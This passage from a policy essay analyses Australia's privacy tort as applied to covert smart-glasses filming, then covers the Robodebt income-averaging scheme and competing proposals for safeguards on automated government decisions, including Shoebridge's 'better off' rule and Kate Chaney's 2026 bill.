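The small number of cases so far counts against the Ai Group's fear, but it also fits the opposite concern, raised by Electronic Frontiers Australia in 2024, that the cost of going to court would exclude most ordinary people, leaving "bespoke protection to those that can afford it". A developer's chief executive, a politician's wife and a well-known restaurateur are not representative of Australians, though prominent people's cases are also the ones that get reported. State courts can hear these claims, which may keep some costs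 down, and a plaintiff need not pay for evidence of damage, but a person who loses may still have to pay the other side's lawyers.

The Ai Group would have left all privacy complaints to the regulator. That would reduce costs, but under the present law it would leave victims with no remedy against private individuals. Shoebridge relayed a better suggestion from the Human Technology Institute, a university research centre. It proposed that the Privacy Commissioner should be able to investigate complaints about serious invasions and make declarations, which could give people a cheap option alongside suing. Under the 2024 Act, the Commissioner can only ask a court's permission to take part in a case someone else has brought.

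### Smart glasses

In August 2026 Shoebridge discussed glasses with built-in cameras, which the retailer Kmart had begun selling for $89. He said the Privacy Act "still only applies to businesses and agencies", and not to a person nearby wearing a secret camera. This is true of the Act's privacy principles, but the tort, which is also part of the Act, applies to individuals.

He went further in the Australian Greens' *Greens to Introduce Law Targeting Law Targeting Covert Smart Glasses* (2026), where he described people filming others in a change room, on the street or at a child's swimming lesson and said "our law does nothing about it". That is wrong about the change room, where a covert recording would almost certainly satisfy the tort's first four elements and no public interest would justify it. Weatherall and Stilinovic (2026), in *Smart glasses are going mainstream*, add that wearers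 may break state laws against recording private conversations, or the new federal law against doxxing.

Shoebridge is much closer to the truth about filming in the street. A wearer who only films a stranger walking past probably commits no tort, because the stranger is in public view and the intrusion is slight. Posting the clip with humiliating comments would make a claim more plausible, but the plaintiff would still have to show a reasonable expectation of privacy. The swimming lesson falls between the street and the change room. A child's age and state of undress would help the claim, but the presence of other spectators would weaken it.

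Identification is harder to judge. Shoebridge described glasses that "whisper a stranger's name, their job, and social media history" to the wearer. Collecting information can be misuse, and a court can consider the technology used, but also that the information was already online. A claim over a name and job title would probably fail. A claim would be much stronger if the wearer used the glasses to find the new home of a woman who had fled a violent partner.

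Someone with a good claim cannot use it if they never learn of the recording or cannot identify the wearer. A victim who was an adult at the time cannot sue after six years, even if they have only just found out, and one who was a child normally has to sue before turning 21. The tort also exempts anyone under 18 from liability, which matters when the wearer is a school student. Writing as Privacy Commissioner in *Surveillance wearables*, Kind says that the tort is available against wearers and that companies receiving their footage must comply with the Privacy Act. But she accepts that the Act's other rules may not apply if the footage stays on the wearer's own device.

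The law therefore addresses the worst uses but does little about routine covert filming. Shoebridge's proposed bill would make it a clear breach of the Privacy Act to film people with these devices, or to store or share the footage, without their consent. The privacy and online safety regulators could investigate complaints and issue penalties. This would spare victims the cost of suing, but a wearer could hardly get consent from everyone on a busy street. Shoebridge accepts that people may have good reasons to film in public with phones. He would still make it unlawful to film the same harmless street scene through glasses without consent, because people can't tell they are being recorded. That reason supports requiring a visible light or a sound, which he has also called for, at least as well as it supports a ban.

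The bill would also ban imports of wearable cameras for 12 months, with an exemption for genuine disability aids. In *Television interview*, Rowland cited a University of Sydney study in which about 60% of a sample of point-of-view footage uploaded from smart glasses was potentially harassing. That is alarming, but uploaded clips are a poor guide to how most owners use their glasses. She also said that the blindness charity Vision Australia had called the technology a game changer. Shoebridge's exemption might not help blind users, because some of them rely on the same consumer models he wants to ban. The ban would slow sales while Parliament wrote better rules, but it would not affect glasses already in the country.

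The government left an import ban out of its draft bill, though Rowland said she had not ruled anything out. Hamilton Locke's *Avoiding the regulatory whack-a-mole* notes that the government's consultation paper relies partly on the tort to deal with harm from wearable devices. According to EducationHQ's *The eyes have it*, Rowland also warned of consequences for trade and international legal obligations, and wanted councils and businesses to set their own conditions of entry in the meantime. The Greens planned to introduce their bill in September with support from independents, but EducationHQ's *Better cheats but poorer learners* judged it unlikely to advance without government backing.

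## Automated government decisions after Robodebt

People harmed by an unlawful government decision can rarely use the privacy tort, because agencies that act in good faith are exempt from it. They need other protection, particularly from automated decision-making (ADM), in which a computer program makes all or a substantial part of a decision. Most of the Australian debate about how to control ADM stems from Robodebt, the federal scheme that raised welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income.

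### How averaging created debts

Australian unemployment benefits fall as a person's income rises, fortnight by fortnight. Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other half. They correctly report no income in each of the 13 benefit fortnights. Robodebt would have treated them like this:

1. Tax records show that the person earned $26,000 that year.
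2. The program divides $26,000 by 26 and gets $1,000 a fortnight.
3. It compares that figure with the zero the person reported, and so invents $1,000 of income for every benefit fortnight, or $13,000 in all.
4. The agency demands back the benefits that someone with that income should not have received, unless the person can prove the figure wrong.

The person owes nothing. Someone who actually earned $1,000 every fortnight and hid it would have the same tax record, so the average cannot distinguish an honest claimant from a dishonest one and is at most a reason to ask questions.

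Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, explains that Robodebt was legally flawed because the government used averages in place of actual fortnightly income, made people disprove their debts, and had no real evidence that the debts existed. Government departments already held data showing that many claimants' incomes varied. The scheme raised 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off $1.751 billion, and a further settlement in 2025 brought the total to about $2.4 billion.

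The Royal Commission into the scheme reported in July 2023 and made two recommendations about automation. Recommendation 17.1 was that the government consider legislating a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. Under the same recommendation, people should have a clear path to review, departments should explain on their websites how the process works, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 was that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Because both recommendations use the word "consider", the government could accept them without promising to legislate.

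The Attorney-General's Department counted 46 Acts that authorise ADM, some with detailed safeguards and some with none, in its 2024 consultation paper *Use of automated decision-making by government*. But the department had not comprehensively audited how much ADM federal agencies used, according to *Automated decision-making*, a chapter of the report from the Australian Senate's 2024 inquiry into artificial intelligence.

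### Shoebridge's "better off" rule

Shoebridge was deputy chair of that inquiry. The committee wanted the government to implement both Robodebt recommendations, along with the Privacy Act review's proposals on ADM. In his additional comments for the Australian Greens, Shoebridge supported this and also recommended that the government use ADM without human intervention only where it leaves the people subject to the decision "better off". He reasoned that Robodebt had made the public distrustful, so the government should assure people that automation would be in their interest as well as transparent. He did not define "better off" or say who would judge it.

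Shoebridge's rule differs from the main foreign models. The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based only on automated processing if it affects them significantly. Canada requires human review of certain high-risk government decisions. Both depend on how much is at stake, whereas Shoebridge's rule depends on whether the person gains or loses. Under his rule, a program acting alone could approve a $50,000 grant but could not issue a $20 fine.

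An automatic grant is the easiest case. If a program checks an applicant's age and approves a payment for anyone over 18, the applicant gets the money sooner and nobody needs to intervene. The main risk is that the program pays too much and the agency later asks for the money back. Some laws already waive a debt caused by the agency's own error if the person took the money in good faith and repayment would cause severe hardship. Shoebridge's rule would be safer with a similar waiver.

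A debt notice fails the test even if the debt is real, so an official would have to be involved in every one, which would be expensive. Spending an hour on each of Robodebt's 794,000 debts would have kept about 450 officials busy for a year, but it would still have cost far less than $2.4 billion.

A refusal takes nothing from the applicant, but it does not leave them better off, so on a plain reading it would need an official too. The Attorney-General's Department objected to a similar idea because, where the law leaves no discretion and referral would not change the outcome, sending a case to a human adds cost and delay for no benefit. A 17-year-old who applies for an adult payment would get the same answer, only later. This is a good objection when the facts are certain. But a decision that involves no discretion can still rest on a mistake of fact, as when a program misreads a date of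 birth, or when Robodebt applied fixed arithmetic to incorrect facts.

Care assessments are the hardest case, because an agency could argue that even a poor award passes Shoebridge's test by giving the person something. If an older person needs 20 hours of help a week and a program awards 10, they are better off than with no help but get only half of what they need. Senator Scarr raised a similar concern in *Senate Speech* about the Integrated Assessment Tool, which the government uses to decide who is eligible for aged care at home. He described the case of a person with motor neurone disease who was seeking more support, and said he was concerned by reports that assessors could not override the tool's algorithm.

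The rule therefore needs a baseline. The fairest is what the person is legally entitled to, but if a program could identify that reliably, there would be little need for the rule. It is also unclear whether the test applies to each person or to everyone the program deals with. If it applies to everyone together, an agency could justify automating refusals on the grounds that faster processing leaves applicants better off on average, and the agency itself would presumably judge whether the test was met.

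In a workable version, a program would calculate each result before anyone issued it, approve requests that could be granted in full, and pass every other case to an official. The Attorney-General's Department raised nearly the same option for particularly sensitive decisions, with the system making only the beneficial ones and referring any that might be adverse. This would deal with grants, debts and refusals without anyone having to judge a person's overall welfare. It would help less with care assessments, because people often don't ask for a set amount, and officials would probably have to decide almost all of them.

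### Whether a human would have stopped Robodebt

An official who received the $1,000 figure and signed the notice would have made the same legal error as the program by treating an average as proof.

The Royal Commission nonetheless considered human intervention one of the most effective safeguards against failures of automated systems. In the example above, an official who asked for payslips would have found that the person earned nothing while on benefits. But that official would have needed instructions to look for evidence, enough time to do it and the power to cancel the debt. In aged care, human assessors took part in the process but reportedly could not change the result. Peter Leonard of the Law Council of Australia told the AI inquiry that the humans involved must also have the skills to evaluate the systems they rely on.

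Shoebridge's phrase "without human intervention" therefore needs a definition as much as "better off" does. An agency could claim to comply by having someone click "approve" several hundred times a day. Under a better rule, the official would have to check the evidence and would be free to reach a different decision.

Checking individual cases is also an inefficient way to find an error that affects all of them. One reviewer with the worked example could have found the flaw in Robodebt before the first notice went out. In its paper, the department considered requiring whoever authorises a system to be satisfied that its programming complies with administrative law, and accepted that complaints may come too late to prevent considerable harm. Carney argues that recent reforms have restored adequate ways to correct individual errors but have neglected system-wide harm. This makes the audit body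 in Recommendation 17.2 at least as important as having a human in each decision, and Shoebridge supported both.

### Notices, explanations, review and limits

The proposals for controlling ADM involve four main safeguards, which would have helped a Robodebt victim to very different degrees:

- A general notice in a privacy policy would have told them that the agency used a program and income data to raise debts. It would not have told them that their own debt was wrong.
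- An explanation on request would have shown them that the agency had divided their yearly income by 26, which many people could have recognised as a mistake.
- Human review would have cancelled the debt, provided that the reviewer insisted on real evidence.
- A limit on what agencies may automate could have stopped the notice from going out, without the victim having to do anything. Shoebridge's "better off" rule is a limit of this kind.

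Parliament has enacted the general notice for both agencies and businesses. From 10 December 2026, under APPs 1.7 to 1.9, a regulated entity that uses personal information in automated decision-making must list the kinds of decisions and information involved in its privacy policy. OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) describes the duty as covering programs that "make or inform" decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or interests. An entity therefore can't avoid the duty just by having an official make the final decision.

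If Shoebridge's own argument about consent is right, though, hardly anyone will read these notices. Their main readers will be journalists, advocates and regulators, who could use them to find out which decisions each agency automates. That has some value, since the government has no full audit of its own.

The right to an explanation has made less progress. In his comments on the 2024 privacy bill, Shoebridge only reported that submissions sought it. He endorsed it in the AI inquiry, where the committee recommended letting people request meaningful information about how an entity makes substantially automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The government had agreed to this in September 2023, but by April 2026 it said it was "considering" the proposal, which sounds like a step back.

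One reason for hesitation is that people can already request reasons for many government decisions, and the department thought they should be able to whether a human or a program made the decision. The new right would probably add more to people's rights against private companies, for instance when a bank's program refuses someone a loan. Decisions made by machine learning are also harder to explain. These systems find their own patterns in past data, and even their programmers may be unable to say why they reached a particular result. Most federal ADM is much simpler and applies fixed rules, which an agency should be able to explain.

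The best argument for also having a limit is that explanations and review depend on people coming forward, and someone who trusts an official letter may pay without questioning it.

### The government's case and its April 2026 response

In its response to the AI inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) answered Shoebridge's recommendation and the committee's two on ADM in one general statement. It repeated that it had accepted the Royal Commission's two recommendations and said the Attorney-General's Department was developing a legal framework. It did not accept or reject the "better off" rule, or discuss which decisions should involve a human.

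The government argued that ADM could improve services if agencies used it fairly, transparently and lawfully. The department's 2024 paper had argued that people make mistakes because laws are complex and change often, and because staff turn over quickly and work under pressure. A well-designed program, it said, can decide many cases almost instantly and treat similar cases alike. The paper's examples include business name registration, airport SmartGates and noise certificates for drones.

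These are good reasons to reject the New South Wales Council for Civil Liberties' proposal to put a human in every public sector decision, but much weaker reasons to reject Shoebridge's rule, which would still allow instant approvals. SmartGates let most travellers through and send the rest to an officer, and the drone system automatically approves low-risk applications. These examples, both the government's own, suggest that something like his rule can work where there is a clear "yes".

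Progress on the framework has been slow. *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (Attorney-General's Department, 2024) records that the public consultation closed in January 2025, after officials had spoken with 46 stakeholders and received more than 40 submissions. In July 2026, Rowland, Wells and colleagues promised in *AI Consumer safety priorities* a framework to "better regulate" ADM in federal agencies. This was firmer than the April response, which referred to "an enabling environment", but the ministers gave no date and did not say which decisions they would restrict.

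In November, the government was planning a dedicated AI regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It is unclear whether this regulator would do the auditing the Royal Commission had in mind. If its powers covered only AI, they would exclude most federal ADM and would have excluded Robodebt, which relied on simple division.

### Welfare, disability and whole-of-government bills

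The Greens' main proposal for welfare decisions came from Senator Penny Allman-Payne, the party's social services spokesperson, not from Shoebridge. In August 2025 she and the independent MP Andrew Wilkie introduced a bill to restrict which welfare decisions the government could automate without human oversight. It would also restore a six-year limit on recovering debts and give the social services department a duty of care towards the people it pays. Australian Greens' *Greens and crossbench join in parliament push to honor Robodebt Royal Commission* (2025) cites an Ombudsman's finding that an automated system had unlawfully cancelled about 1,000 people's payments between April 2022 and July 2024, despite warnings from external lawyers. If so, unlawful automation continued even after the Royal Commission had reported.

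The government's 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disability, took the opposite approach. Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, and Sarah Sacher criticised the bill in an article for UTS (2026), a Sydney university, while Parliament was debating it in June. They wrote that it expressly allowed the government to automate decisions involving "discretion" and "evaluative" judgment, including how much support a person needs. It also removed the usual internal review of automated decisions by a more senior officer. The head of the agency could intervene instead, but did not have to.

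The government had talked about automating "low-value, routine claims" with clearly defined criteria. Santow and Sacher were less worried about those, since a calculator is faster and more reliable than long division by hand. They objected that the bill went much further than the government's stated purpose and left the content of the safeguards to guidance that Parliament would not write. Their objection seems right, because if the government wants to automate only routine claims, it loses little by writing that limit into the law.

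Santow and Sacher would limit automation according to the kind of judgment a decision requires. For disability and aged care, this works better than Shoebridge's rule, because an official would have to weigh a person's needs however generous the resulting award. But their limit might not have stopped Robodebt, because the government treated the debts as a matter of arithmetic. Shoebridge's rule would have required an official to check the program's result before each notice went out. Each limit covers cases the other misses, and a law could include both.

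Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 that comes closer to a complete framework. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a parliamentary tracking page with a machine-written summary, describes its main features. Agencies could not automate discretionary judgments, with some exceptions. They would have to assess risks beforehand, notify the people affected and give them meaningful explanations. Humans would need to be able to override high-risk systems. A public register would list the systems, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman could audit them, which would largely carry out Recommendation 17.2.

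The bill is weaker than Shoebridge's rule in one respect. An official who can override a program need not look at every case, so a wrong debt notice could still go out before anyone had checked it. To prevent this, the audits and risk assessments would have to catch the program's faulty rule first.

In her statement *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), Kate Chaney MP argued that the government was fixing one broken system at a time. She said it had given an algorithm the final say on aged care funding for most of a year and, after a Senate revolt, had let humans correct only "clearly incorrect" results. She also said that more than 80% of the people she surveyed were uncomfortable with automated government decisions about them. Respondents to an MP's own survey may not be typical, and discomfort does not show which safeguards people would choose. Her aged care example is stronger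 evidence, because it shows an agency repeating a known mistake three years after the Royal Commission. Labor has a majority in the House of Representatives, so the bill cannot pass without the government's support.
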